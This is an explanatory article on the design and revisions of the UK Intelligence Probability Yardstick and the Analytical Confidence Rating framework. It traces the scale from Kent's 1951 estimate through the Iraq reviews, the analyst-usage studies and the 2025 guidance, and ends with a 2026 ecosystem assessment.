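# The UK Intelligence Probability Yardstick: Design and Revisions

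## The first British scale and how it fared in tests, to 2018

The Probability Yardstick (the Yardstick) is the scale that British intelligence analysts use to give words of probability a numerical meaning. It has seven ranges with gaps between them, and each range has its own set terms. "Likely", for example, means roughly 55% to 75%. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for the government's intelligence analysts, prescribes it for the whole UK intelligence assessment community. The Yardstick developed from a six-range scale that Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organisation, drew up in the 2000s.

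### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 the US intelligence community issued an estimate of the chances that the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgement was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to found the Office of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had worked on the text. A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled answering that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower.

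Kent then asked the same question of his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This troubled him more than the chairman's misreading had, because the Board had never agreed on what the sentence meant and had been approving others like it for five months. The follow-up estimate, *NIE 29 1* (1951), still repeated the phrase word for word.

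Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew two lessons. The first was that writers should keep "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and so should never strengthen or weaken it with an adjective. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" implies odds without specifying them.

The second lesson was a table of fixed terms. They first took 11 phrases and looked for a number to suit each one, which gave distinctions much finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five steps, with margins in percentage points: "almost certain" (93% ± 6), "probable" (75% ± 12), "chances about even" (50% ± 10), "probably not" (30% ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7% ± 5). These ranges left gaps from the start, between 12% and 20% and between 60% and 63%. Kent also noticed a problem in the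 lower half of the scale. A 30% chance that something important is true is news, but a reader who sees "improbable" will probably take it as a dismissal.

The table never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision and that readers would ignore them anyway. Kent regretfully conceded the point about readers. Synonyms also multiplied, and no drafter could tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just added broke the rules. Foster left early, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though he kept lobbying colleagues individually. In a survey from the same period, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other terms, which suggests that Kent had not exaggerated the problem.

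### Iraq and the Defence Intelligence scale

British interest in fixed terms followed the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The government had made its public case in a dossier of September 2002, which drew on national intelligence assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). A committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler later reviewed the intelligence. In *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004), the committee found that the dossier had abbreviated JIC judgements and left out their caveats. It said that the dossier's language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case" (quoted in RFE/RL, 2004), and it called the omission of the JIC's warnings a serious weakness.

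Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had a related complaint, that the key judgements in the JIC's own assessment of 9 September 2002 did not bring out the gaps in what Britain knew about Iraqi chemical and biological weapons. The government replied that the JIC had acknowledged the uncertainty. After the Butler Review, the front page of every JIC assessment carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it, but the box did not settle what "likely" meant.

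The psychologist Mandeep Dhami loosely connects the British scale with this episode. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, writes that Iraq helped move intelligence organisations to reconsider standard vocabularies, and cites Butler. Philip Davies, who studies intelligence at Brunel University, is more specific. In *The Defence Intelligence Daily ‘Intelligence Update’*, he attributes the scale to an internal review of analytical methods at Defence Intelligence, led by Stuart Jack, which was one of the main British responses to the criticism over Iraq. In his view, the analysts had taken trouble to express their doubts, but in conventions that other analysts understood and politicians did not. He adds that confusion between "possibly" and "probably" came up repeatedly in the inquiries.

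In the official account, Defence Intelligence (2023) says only that it developed the scale in the "early 2000s", and doesn't say why. Dhami dates it to the "mid-2000s". If Davies is right about the origin, the later date fits better, because a review that answered criticism of the Iraq intelligence is very unlikely to have reported before 2003 or 2004.

The scale, as Dhami gives it, has ten terms in six ranges:

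| Terms | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, highly unlikely | under 10% | 10 points |
| Improbable, unlikely | 15–20% | 5 points |
| Realistic possibility | 25–50% | 25 points |
| Probable, likely | 55–70% | 15 points |
| Very probable, highly likely | 75–85% | 10 points |
| Almost certain | over 90% | 10 points |

Between the ranges lie five gaps of five points each, which together take up a quarter of the scale. Dhami objected that an analyst whose honest judgement falls into a gap has to distort it to fit a neighbouring range. (The case for gaps belongs with the later Yardstick, which kept them.)

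The ranges also differ greatly in width. "Unlikely" covers five percentage points and "realistic possibility" covers 25. As a result, the two halves of the scale do not mirror each other, and a reader who assumes that "unlikely" is the reverse of "likely" will make mistakes. If an analyst thinks an attack is "unlikely", at 15% to 20%, the chance of no attack is 80% to 85%, which the scale calls "highly likely". If the analyst thinks an attack is "likely", at 60%, the chance of no attack is 40%, which the scale calls a "realistic possibility".

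"Realistic possibility" is the oddest entry. Kent's first rule forbade putting an adjective in front of "possibility", and the phrase sounds much like the "serious possibility" of 1951. According to Dhami, Alan Barnes, who ran a Canadian intelligence unit with its own scale, banned it there as a compound probability. But the phrase does address a problem Kent had found, because it lets analysts describe a 30% chance without seeming to dismiss it. Defence Intelligence also defined it with numbers, which nobody had done for "serious possibility". Its handbook, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, rejected "possible" on its own, classing it with "could", "might" and "may" as the probabilistic equivalent of weasel words.

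By the early 2010s the scale was well established in print. Davies traces it, under its original name "Uncertainty Yardstick", to the 2011 third edition of the armed forces' joint doctrine on intelligence and to a 2016 edition of the handbook. Dhami cites a 2012 Defence Intelligence guidance note, *Communicating Uncertainty*, for her version. She also refers to a 2013 note, *Probabilistic Language*, from the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the JIC. Guidance of this kind had therefore spread from the Ministry of Defence to the centre of government within about a decade.

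### What analysts meant by the words

Nobody had based the British ranges on research into how people use the terms. The same was true of Kent's table and of the American scale, which has seven ranges without gaps and is now in ICD 203, the US intelligence directive on analytic standards. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the British and American scales with how working analysts used the terms.

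Thirty-four Canadian analysts taking an intermediate intelligence course rated how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could stand in for a term such as "unlikely". The ratings ran from "not at all" to "absolutely". An analyst's ratings for a term form a curve, which psychologists call a membership function. It peaks at the probability that suits the term best and falls away on either side, so it also shows how wide a range of probabilities the term can cover. The researchers averaged the analysts' curves for each term and set the border between neighbouring terms where their average curves crossed. This put "unlikely" at 20% to 40%.

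The researchers then tested these ranges against the answers of 27 UK analysts who had done a similar task. They counted how often the probability that an analyst thought best for a term fell inside a given range. On average, it fell inside the Defence Intelligence range 56% of the time, the American range 53% of the time, and the range from Canadian usage 79% of the time. Ranges built from the Canadians' peaks alone scored 58%, so the extra information in the full curves evidently mattered.

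The averages conceal a sharp divide between the ends of the British scale and its middle. The supplement in which Ho and colleagues set out their results term by term gives these figures:

| Term | Defence Intelligence range | UK analysts inside it | Range from Canadian usage | UK analysts inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | under 10% | 76% | 0–10% | 76% |
| Highly unlikely | under 10% | 72% | 10–20% | 76% |
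| Unlikely | 15–20% | 42% | 20–40% | 63% |
| Probably | 55–70% | 24% | 50–80% | 68% |
| Very likely | 75–85% | 38% | 80–90% | 75% |
| Almost certain | over 90% | 96% | 90–100% | 96% |

The official ranges did about as well as the new ones at the extremes but badly in the middle. UK analysts' best value for "unlikely" averaged 28%, which falls in the official range for "realistic possibility". Their best value for "probably" averaged 79%, which falls in the range for "highly likely". On these middle terms, British analysts were closer to the American scale than to their own, and 84% of them fell within the American range for "probably", 55% to 80%.

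Some of this is an artefact of the method. The probabilities on offer were in steps of ten, so the official range for "unlikely" contained only one of them, 20%, while the range from Canadian usage contained three. A wider range captures more answers whether or not it is a better range. The American range for "remote", 1% to 5%, contained none of the values and so scored zero. The scoring was lenient at the ends of the British scale, because the researchers treated "under 10%" as 0% to 10% and "over 90%" as 90% to 100%.

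The headline averages also need care, because they include a perfect score for both sets of ranges on "even chance", a term that the Defence Intelligence scale doesn't contain. The arithmetic suggests that the British average includes a score at or near zero for "realistic possibility" as well. On the six terms in the table, the averages are 58% and 76%, which is still a wide difference, though not quite the published one. Each term had about 25 answers, so one analyst's answer changes a term's score by about four percentage points.

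Dhami, who co-wrote the 2015 study, later asked analysts to describe probabilities in words, rather than to assign numbers to words. She drew 60 names at random from one UK intelligence organisation, and 26 analysts took part. Each saw 11 circles with a pointer to spin, and described in words the chance that the pointer would land on black. The black share of the circle ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

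The 26 analysts used 145 distinct phrases, even after Dhami had merged close variants such as "certain" and "certainly". The average analyst used about ten, more than the number of ranges on the scale. None of them wrote "realistic possibility", although three of the circles, at 30%, 40% and 50%, fell within its range. "Unlikely" was one of the two most widely shared terms, and analysts applied it to probabilities from 10% to 40%. They used "likely" for 60% to 80% and "possible" for 10% to 60%. Usage was consistent only at the ends and exact middle of the probability range. Analysts kept "impossible" for 0%, and "even chance" and "as likely as not" for 50%.

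With only 26 participants, the study supports some of its findings better than others. The variety of language is probably real, since an earlier study of 119 CIA analysts, which Dhami describes, found 170 phrases. The comparisons with individual ranges are less reliable. Analysts put "improbable" at 30% to 40%, far above the official 15% to 20%, but only two of them used the word. They put "remote" at 10%, just outside the official "under 10%", but the only circle in that range had no black on it, and nobody would call a zero chance remote. The task may also partly explain why "realistic possibility" was missing. The phrase suits a judgement about what a foreign government might do, but would be strange for a spinner whose odds are visible.

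The two studies disagree about synonyms. In the Canadian ratings, Ho and colleagues could not distinguish "likely" from "probably", which supports the British scale's pairing of the two. They also could not distinguish "very likely" from "almost certain", which the scale puts in separate categories. Dhami's analysts mostly did not treat the official pairs as interchangeable, but this is weak evidence because so few of them used the rarer terms.

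Both studies concerned people who write intelligence. Dhami noted that it was unknown whether the ministers and commanders who read it understood the terms as Defence Intelligence meant them, and experiments on readers came later. She recommended more ranges, of equal width, and terms that analysts already use consistently, with "even chance" or "as likely as not" for the middle of the scale. Equal widths would be hard to reconcile with the rest of that advice, because the ranges based on the Canadians' usage varied from 10 to 30 percentage points wide. The present Yardstick has one more range than the old scale, but it keeps "realistic possibility", now for about 40% to just under 50%.

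## The seven-range Yardstick and the gaps between its ranges

The UK government published the present Yardstick on 24 March 2025 with these terms and limits:

| Range | Term |
|---|---|
| above 0% to about 5% | Remote chance |
| about 10% to about 20% | Highly unlikely |
| about 25% to about 35% | Unlikely |
| about 40% to just under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| about 55% to about 75% | Likely, probable |
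| about 80% to about 90% | Highly likely |
| about 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain |

The official table marks most of the limits with an "approximately" sign (≈), but three are exact. "Remote chance" starts above 0%, "almost certain" ends below 100%, and "realistic possibility" ends below 50%, so it always means less likely than not. The scale has no term for certainty, so an analyst who is sure of something has to write plainly that it will or won't happen. Such judgements are not rare. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which analysts gave 29.5% of 1,514 strategic intelligence forecasts a probability of 0% or 100%.

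The table has eight terms, compared with ten in the old Defence Intelligence scale. It omits "improbable" and "very probable", each of which was used by only two of the 26 analysts in Dhami's study. "Remote", now "remote chance", no longer shares a range with "highly unlikely".

### When the seven ranges appeared

No known source dates the change from six ranges to seven. In 2023 Defence Intelligence called the Yardstick an "updated form" of its own earlier scale but did not say when it was updated. The National Crime Agency (2018), which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime, printed the earliest known copy of the seven-range version in its annual threat assessment and credited the scale to PHIA. The assessment was out by 14 May 2018, when WiredGov reported it in *National Crime Agency publishes 2018 analysis of serious and organised crime threats* (2018).

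Ho and colleagues still printed the six-range scale in December 2015. Dhami called it "current" in 2018, but she relied on guidance from 2012 and 2013. The change to seven ranges therefore probably came between late 2015 and the spring of 2018. It could have come earlier if the psychologists were working from an old document, and Defence Intelligence may have kept its own scale for a time after PHIA issued a common one.

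The National Crime Agency's version differs slightly from PHIA's 2025 table. It is a graphic with the seven terms above a row of numbers from 0% to 100%, without "approximately" signs. The 0% and 100% may only mark the ends of the drawing. "Realistic possibility" ends at 50% rather than just below it, so an even chance is, taken literally, a "realistic possibility" in the graphic but not in PHIA's table. The numbers are the same in the agency's *National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime* (2020) and its *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026).

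The Yardstick does not seem to have changed in 2026. The agency printed the same seven ranges that year, and the UK government had listed no amendment to its guidance by mid-2026.

### The same probability on both scales

One extra range sounds like a small change, but the revision moved most of the borders:

| Probability | Six-range scale | Present Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Remote, highly unlikely | Gap |
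| 18% | Improbable, unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 30% | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| 37% | Realistic possibility | Gap |
| 45% | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |
| 72% | Gap | Likely, probable |
| 77% | Very probable, highly likely | Gap |
| 92% | Almost certain | Gap |

Only one of these eight probabilities, 45%, keeps the same term. Anyone who compares an assessment from 2012 with one from 2020 needs to know which scale each author used, because the old and new ranges for some terms don't overlap. "Unlikely" used to mean 15% to 20% and now means 25% to 35%. "Highly unlikely" used to mean under 10% and now starts at about 10%.

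The present scale calls a 30% chance "unlikely" again, instead of a "realistic possibility". This brings back Kent's worry that a negative word would make readers dismiss such a chance.

The old scale already had five gaps of five percentage points each, which covered 25 of the 100 points. The Yardstick has six gaps of the same size, which cover 30. Only two gaps are in the same place on both scales, between 20% and 25% and between 50% and 55%.

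The revision removed much of the old scale's lopsidedness. "Highly unlikely" now exactly mirrors "highly likely", and "remote chance" mirrors "almost certain". If an attack is "unlikely", the chance of no attack is about 65% to 75%, which counts as "likely". But if an attack is "likely", the chance of no attack can still be either "unlikely" or a "realistic possibility", because the Yardstick has two terms between 25% and 50% and only one between 50% and 75%.

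### The new ranges and analysts' own usage

The new ranges are also closer to what British analysts told Ho and colleagues they meant by the words. The figures below average the probabilities that the analysts thought best matched each term. The researchers asked about "very likely", which is used here as a substitute for the Yardstick's "highly likely".

| Term | UK analysts' average | Old range | Present range |
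|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 17% | under 10% | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 18% | under 10% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 28% | 15–20% | 25–35% |
| Likely | 74% | 55–70% | 55–75% |
| Probably | 79% | 55–70% | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 83% | 75–85% | 80–90% |
| Almost certainly | 89% | over 90% | 95% to under 100% |

The averages for "highly unlikely", "unlikely" and "likely" were outside the old ranges but are inside the new ones, though "likely" is only just inside. The average for "very likely" is inside its range on both scales. The averages for "probably", "remote chance" and "almost certainly" are still outside their ranges. The average for "probably" now falls in a gap, and the revision moved the ranges for the other two further from their averages.

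The mismatch at the two ends is less serious than it looks. Almost all the analysts (96%) put "almost certain" at 90% or 100%, so the average of 89% must be due to one person who chose a much lower number. About three quarters put "remote chance" at 0% or 10%, and a few high answers raised the average. The analysts could choose only multiples of 10%, not values such as 3% or 97%, so the data can't really test the two end ranges.

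A better criticism is that the analysts hardly distinguished "remote chance" from "highly unlikely". Their average estimates for the two terms were less than two percentage points apart, and the Canadian analysts in the same study treated "remote chance" and "very unlikely" as near synonyms. PHIA now gives "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" separate ranges with a gap between them.

It is not known whether the study prompted the revision. The British government helped to fund the study, and two of the ranges that the researchers built from Canadian usage, 10% to 20% and 80% to 90%, are identical to PHIA's. The government also says that academic research informed its choice of terms and ranges, but it does not name the research. PHIA could have arrived at the same round numbers another way, for instance by starting from the American scale.

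### Why the words have fixed ranges

The government uses fixed ranges mainly so that readers understand a judgement as the analyst intended it. It prefers words to bare numbers because a figure such as 55% would look too precise when most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. Dhami and Mandel (2021) argue in *Words or numbers?* that the benefits of numbers outweigh their drawbacks.

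Fixed ranges are also meant to keep analysts from writing vague judgements. The guidance warns against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making clear what it is. Such a sentence is compatible with both a 2% and a 90% chance of Y, so nobody can say the analyst was wrong, whatever happens. Under the common standards of PHIA (2025), judgements should be testable in principle, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. With a fixed range, a reviewer can also test the probability over many cases. If analysts use "highly likely" properly, roughly 80% to 90% of the judgements they describe that way should turn out to be true.

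Some vague phrases still appear in assessments that use the Yardstick. The National Crime Agency said that it had used the Yardstick throughout its 2018 assessment, yet in a passage on Northern Ireland, written with the local police, it said "there is a potential" for drones to help with drug imports in the near future, which could mean almost any probability. In 2026 the agency wrote that organised criminals' use of drones was "likely to expand in the next few years". The timeframe is loose, but "likely" commits the agency to a probability of about 55% to 75%.

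### Why there are gaps

Defence Intelligence said in its 2023 statement that the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". It did not elaborate, and the 2025 guidance does not explain the gaps. The reasoning is presumably that if two ranges met at 80%, an analyst would have to decide whether a probability was 79% or 81%, and intelligence hardly ever supports such a fine distinction.

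The American scale in ICD 203 has exactly these meeting points:

| ICD 203 term | ICD 203 range | Yardstick term | Yardstick range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| None | None | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
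| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | None | None |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

Adjacent ranges in ICD 203, the American standard, share an endpoint, so two terms apply at each of six values (5%, 20%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%). Dhami criticised ICD 203 for making it harder to choose a term at these values. All six are round numbers, which people tend to pick when they estimate.

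A former US analyst recalls in The Cipher Brief sitting through a few debates over which ICD 203 term applied, and calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome". The analyst says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework at all. This is one person's recollection, and gaps between the ranges would not necessarily have prevented the debates, because two colleagues who disagree about whether an event is "likely" or "highly likely" may disagree about the evidence. If they agree on 77%, they would call it "likely" under ICD 203, but would have to choose a term under the Yardstick, where 77% falls in a gap.

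A further weakness in the official reason for the gaps is that every term the scales share, except those at the two extremes, covers a narrower range in Britain than in America. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45% on the American scale but about 25% to 35% on the British one, which is a more precise claim. If the evidence can't separate 79% from 81%, it can't rule out 77% either. The gaps avoid a false impression of accuracy only if people read the limits loosely, as the "approximately" signs suggest. Each gap is then just an imprecise boundary between terms, and 77% is close enough to 75% to count as "likely".

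Dhami's objection to the old scale, that its gaps distort judgements, applies equally to the new one. The best reply is that few judgements need fall in a gap. There are 19 multiples of five between 0% and 100%, and an analyst who works in five-point steps will find exactly one Yardstick term for each of them except 50%. The old scale had no term for two of them, 10% and 90%, because its end ranges were "under 10%" and "over 90%". ICD 203 has one term for 13 of the 19 and two terms for the other six. An analyst who works this way uses "unlikely" for 25%, 30% and 35%, and doesn't need a term for anything between 35% and 40%.

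It is unclear whether analysts work in steps of five. Dhami's study and that of Ho and colleagues both used steps of ten, so neither could settle the question. Calculation can produce other numbers. For example, if a plot needs two independent stages to succeed, each with a 60% chance, its overall chance is 36%, which lies in a gap. Using the nearest term for such a number distorts it only slightly. No probability in a gap is more than two and a half points from the nearest term's range, whereas "likely" alone covers 55% to 75%.

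Under PHIA's standards, analysts should use the Yardstick, but they may use other language if they state and explain what it means. An analyst could therefore still convey 77%. Most will presumably choose the nearest term, because an explanation takes up space.

Dhami wondered what language analysts would use for probabilities in the gaps, and her results offer limited evidence. The scale then in print had no term for two of her circles, 10% and 90%. Analysts used 18 different phrases for the 10% circle, more than for any other, but only 12 for the 90% circle, fewer than for most. A missing term therefore did not consistently lead to more varied language, although she had not asked the analysts to follow the official scale.

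### No term for an even chance

The gap between 50% and 55% is harder to defend because it leaves no term for an event that is as likely as not. The nearest terms are "realistic possibility", which means that the event probably won't happen, and "likely", which means that it probably will. Kent's table had "chances about even" for this case, and ICD 203 has "roughly even chance".

The analysts in Dhami's study who used "even chance" already kept it for 50%, so a suitable term for that probability exists. None of the 26 analysts used the American wording, which adds "roughly", so "even chance" alone would probably suit a British scale better.

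The government has not explained the omission. One possible defence is that writers use "fifty-fifty" to avoid committing themselves, and without it must decide which way the evidence leans. Analysts may also rarely need the term. Dhami describes a thesis in which Rachel Kesselman searched US National Intelligence Estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s and found no uses of "fifty-fifty" and few of "even chance".

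The defence is weakest where an even chance would be startling. If an analyst thought that a nuclear-armed government had a 50% chance of falling within a month, that would be a grave warning rather than a refusal to commit. "Realistic possibility" would understate it and "likely" would overstate it. Under PHIA's standards, the analyst would do best to write "an even chance" and add "50%". That is easy, but it means going outside the Yardstick to express something most readers would understand at once.

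## Rating confidence separately from probability

An analyst can have high confidence in a probability even when the outcome is hard to predict. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and almost nothing short of finding that the coin is bent would change that figure. By contrast, if a single untested source reports that a general is planning a coup, an analyst may judge a coup "likely" but should have low confidence in that judgement, because the next report could overturn it.

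British analysts therefore use two labels. The probability term describes how likely the event is. Analytical confidence, as the UK government defines it, describes how sound and stable the foundations of that estimate are.

### The Analytical Confidence Rating framework

The government published its Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR) framework alongside the Yardstick in March 2025. Analysts rate their confidence as High, Moderate or Low after looking at three categories:

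| Category | What analysts consider |
|---|---|
| Information Base | The information and sources behind the assessment |
| Analytical Rigour | How they examined that information |
| Complexity and Volatility | How the subject itself affects the assessment, for instance how fast the situation is changing |

Analysts add a written statement identifying the specific source of the remaining uncertainty, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence.

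The Common Analytical Standards, which PHIA published on the same day, call for a "robust Analytical Confidence Method" as well as the Yardstick. Analysts should use the method to show the quality of their information and analysis. Where appropriate, they should also identify signs to watch for, or intelligence to collect, that would change how uncertain they are. The standards' method covers only the first two categories of the AnCR framework, so Complexity and Volatility goes beyond the standards.

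The wording on confidence is older than the AnCR framework. PHIA (2019) included it in the first edition of its guide to the skills analysts need, and PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023) repeats it. Neither document mentions the AnCR framework, but the version updated on 7 January 2025 does. British analysts have therefore had to address confidence since January 2019 at the latest, though it is unclear when they began to use the three ratings. The JIC had taken an earlier step toward this after the Butler Review, when it adopted a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence.

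Under the January 2025 guide, analysts use the Yardstick routinely but the AnCR framework only "where appropriate".

### An invented example

Suppose analysts estimate about a 65% chance that Country A will close its northern border to freight by 30 June. That estimate falls in the Yardstick's "likely" range.

Their Information Base is weak. It consists of one official and satellite images of new barriers at two crossings. The official has been right about other subjects but has never reported on the border, and the barriers could equally be part of a customs upgrade.

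Their Analytical Rigour is good. They compared three explanations of the evidence (a planned closure, a customs upgrade and a bluff in trade talks), and colleagues from another team challenged their conclusion.

Complexity and Volatility counts against them. The president will decide alone, has reversed two similar decisions, and is due to hold trade talks in May. The analysts settle on Low and write:

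> Country A is likely to close its northern border to freight by 30 June (Low confidence). This judgement depends mainly on one official who has not reported on the border before, and the trade talks in May could change the president's mind. Reporting from a second official would increase our confidence.

The first sentence contains the hypothesis, the verbal probability and the timeframe that PHIA wants. If a second official contradicts the first, the analysts may judge the hypothesis "unlikely" with Moderate confidence, so new evidence can raise the confidence rating while lowering the probability.

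The analysts already took their thin evidence into account when they chose the 65% figure, so a reader who lowers it because of the Low rating counts the same doubt twice. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) illustrates this with two urns. One gives a 40% chance of drawing a red marble and the other 80%, and nobody can tell which is which. The chance of drawing red from an urn picked at random is the average, 60%. Anyone who bets as if it were 50% is assuming, without reason, that the 40% urn is the more likely pick.

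### Reasons for keeping the two apart

If confidence doesn't change the odds, a decision-maker may wonder what it is for. Its main use is in deciding whether to act now or wait for more intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with the search for Osama bin Laden, who in the spring of 2011 was thought to be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They imagine analysts telling President Obama that the chance was 70%, but with different prospects for the following month:

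| Prospect | Possible estimates after a month | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally probable | 70% |
| Decisive information possible | 0% (15% chance), 100% (35% chance) or still 70% (50% chance) | 70% |

The probability today is the same in both rows. In the first, the president gains very little by waiting. In the second, he has an even chance of learning the answer within a month, which he can weigh against the risk that bin Laden notices the surveillance and leaves.

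Obama actually received figures ranging from 30% or 40% up to 95%. He complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser think his advisers were using one set of numbers to convey both the likelihood and their doubts about it.

Confidence can also affect whether a government can justify its actions. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, gives the example of al-Kibar, a site in Syria where reports suggested in 2007 that the government was building a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, recalled telling President Bush that the site was of course part of a weapons programme. But he could find no other parts of the programme, so he could report this only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. A single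 label for both probability and confidence would have hidden either Hayden's near-certainty or how thin his evidence was.

American analysts have defined probability and confidence separately for years but have not always kept them separate in practice. The best-documented case is the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, which *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examines. The Estimate opens by explaining that likelihood and confidence differ. Its key judgements then use the word "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable a statement is, and never give both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgement. When the analysts assessed "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007, a reader could not tell whether they saw a 20% or a 60% chance that it had.

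It is harder to establish how common the mistake was. Friedman and Zeckhauser also surveyed 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994, but they did not count how many confused probability with confidence. Only 16 of the estimates (4%) gave any probability in numbers, even loosely, and 70 (18%) discussed several outcomes without indicating how likely each one was. The survey shows that American estimates were vague about probability, but the claim that they confused it with confidence rests mostly on the Iran estimate.

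The same Iran estimate called it "unlikely" that the country would be able to enrich enough uranium for a bomb by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could mean a 10% or a 40% chance, and that either figure could rest on speculation or on reliable information. The British system would distinguish all four cases. On the Yardstick, 10% is "highly unlikely" and 40% is a "realistic possibility", and the confidence rating would separate speculation from reliable information.

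### What readers do with a confidence rating

Separate labels for probability and confidence help only if readers can use both, and the best direct evidence is discouraging. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) gave participants (275 in the first experiment and 796 in the second) descriptions of three overseas military operations, along with analysts' judgements about them. Participants estimated probabilities and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. One group saw only the probability and confidence phrases. The second and third groups also saw a table of numerical ranges, which for the third group varied with the level of confidence. A fourth group saw these varying ranges in the text itself.

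Numbers helped participants understand the probability phrases but not the confidence levels. Participants misinterpreted confidence both in how precise they made their own estimates and in their decisions about operations. They still did so when the confidence level was built into the numbers.

Explaining the uncertainty did help. In a third experiment, with 510 participants, Duke told some of them where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and their approval of the operation then matched the confidence level better. This supports the British practice of adding a written statement, and suggests that the statement matters more than the rating. The support is modest, because Duke tried such explanations in two experiments and reports the improvement for one of them. Duke also expected readers to link confidence to the precision of an estimate, a link that isn't part of the AnCR framework.

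Friedman and Zeckhauser are more optimistic. They divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable people could hold, and how far new information might shift the estimate. In one experiment, each of the three separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, untrained people recruited online could tell the three apart when making political forecasts. These results are compatible with Duke's if people can reason about specific doubts but struggle with a word such as "low" on its own.

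This division exposes a weakness in having a single rating. Climate scientists, for example, can base their forecasts on detailed simulations and still disagree widely because they use different models. Their evidence is reliable but the range of reasonable opinion is broad, and a single rating of High or Low can't convey both. In the bin Laden case, analysts may have had only low or medium confidence by April 2011, but they had used up nearly every means of learning more. A Low rating would have suggested waiting for more information when little was likely to come. The written statement could correct this impression only if the analysts said plainly that they expected no new information.

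### Problems with scoring and transparency

Reviewers can test the Yardstick's terms against events, but not the confidence ratings, because High, Moderate and Low have no numerical meaning. Since the government says confidence reflects how susceptible a judgement is to change, reviewers could at least test whether analysts revise Low judgements more often than High ones. But the framework does not specify how much more often, so almost any difference would count as a success. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose forecasting how far the estimate might move by a set date, and reviewers could score those forecasts.

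The government also says that a standard process makes the ratings less subjective. That process relies on a PHIA evaluation tool, which the published guidance mentions but does not reproduce, so outsiders can't tell how analysts combine the three categories. In the border example, outsiders can't say whether Low was the correct rating, because good analysis might be enough to offset the single source and raise it to Moderate.

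### Both labels in a published assessment

The UK Government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) shows how the system works in public. Seddon (2026), in *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government*, noted that it applies the methods used for major security threats to the loss of nature. It has seven key judgements, shortened here:

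| Judgement | Yardstick term | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Without major intervention, ecosystem degradation will continue to 2050 and beyond | Highly likely | High |
| 2. The knock-on risks will include instability, conflict and migration | Likely | Moderate |
| 3. Severe degradation of critical ecosystems would cause water insecurity and much lower crop yields | Highly likely | High |
| 4. Every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse | None | High |
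| 5. Some ecosystems will start to collapse from 2030 and others from 2050 | Realistic possibility | Low |
| 6. Countries exposed sooner will act to secure their interests | Likely | Moderate |
| 7. Without much greater resilience, the UK could maintain food security if collapse drives competition for food | Unlikely | Moderate |

The fifth judgement uses "realistic possibility", which means a chance of about 40% to just under 50%. The government attributes its low confidence to the number of causes involved, the feedback between them and a lack of data, particularly for the Congo. It adds that the thresholds for collapse could be higher or lower than scientists have identified. A planner should therefore prepare for a nearly even chance and expect the estimate to rise or fall. It would be a serious mistake to read "Low confidence" as "this probably won't happen".

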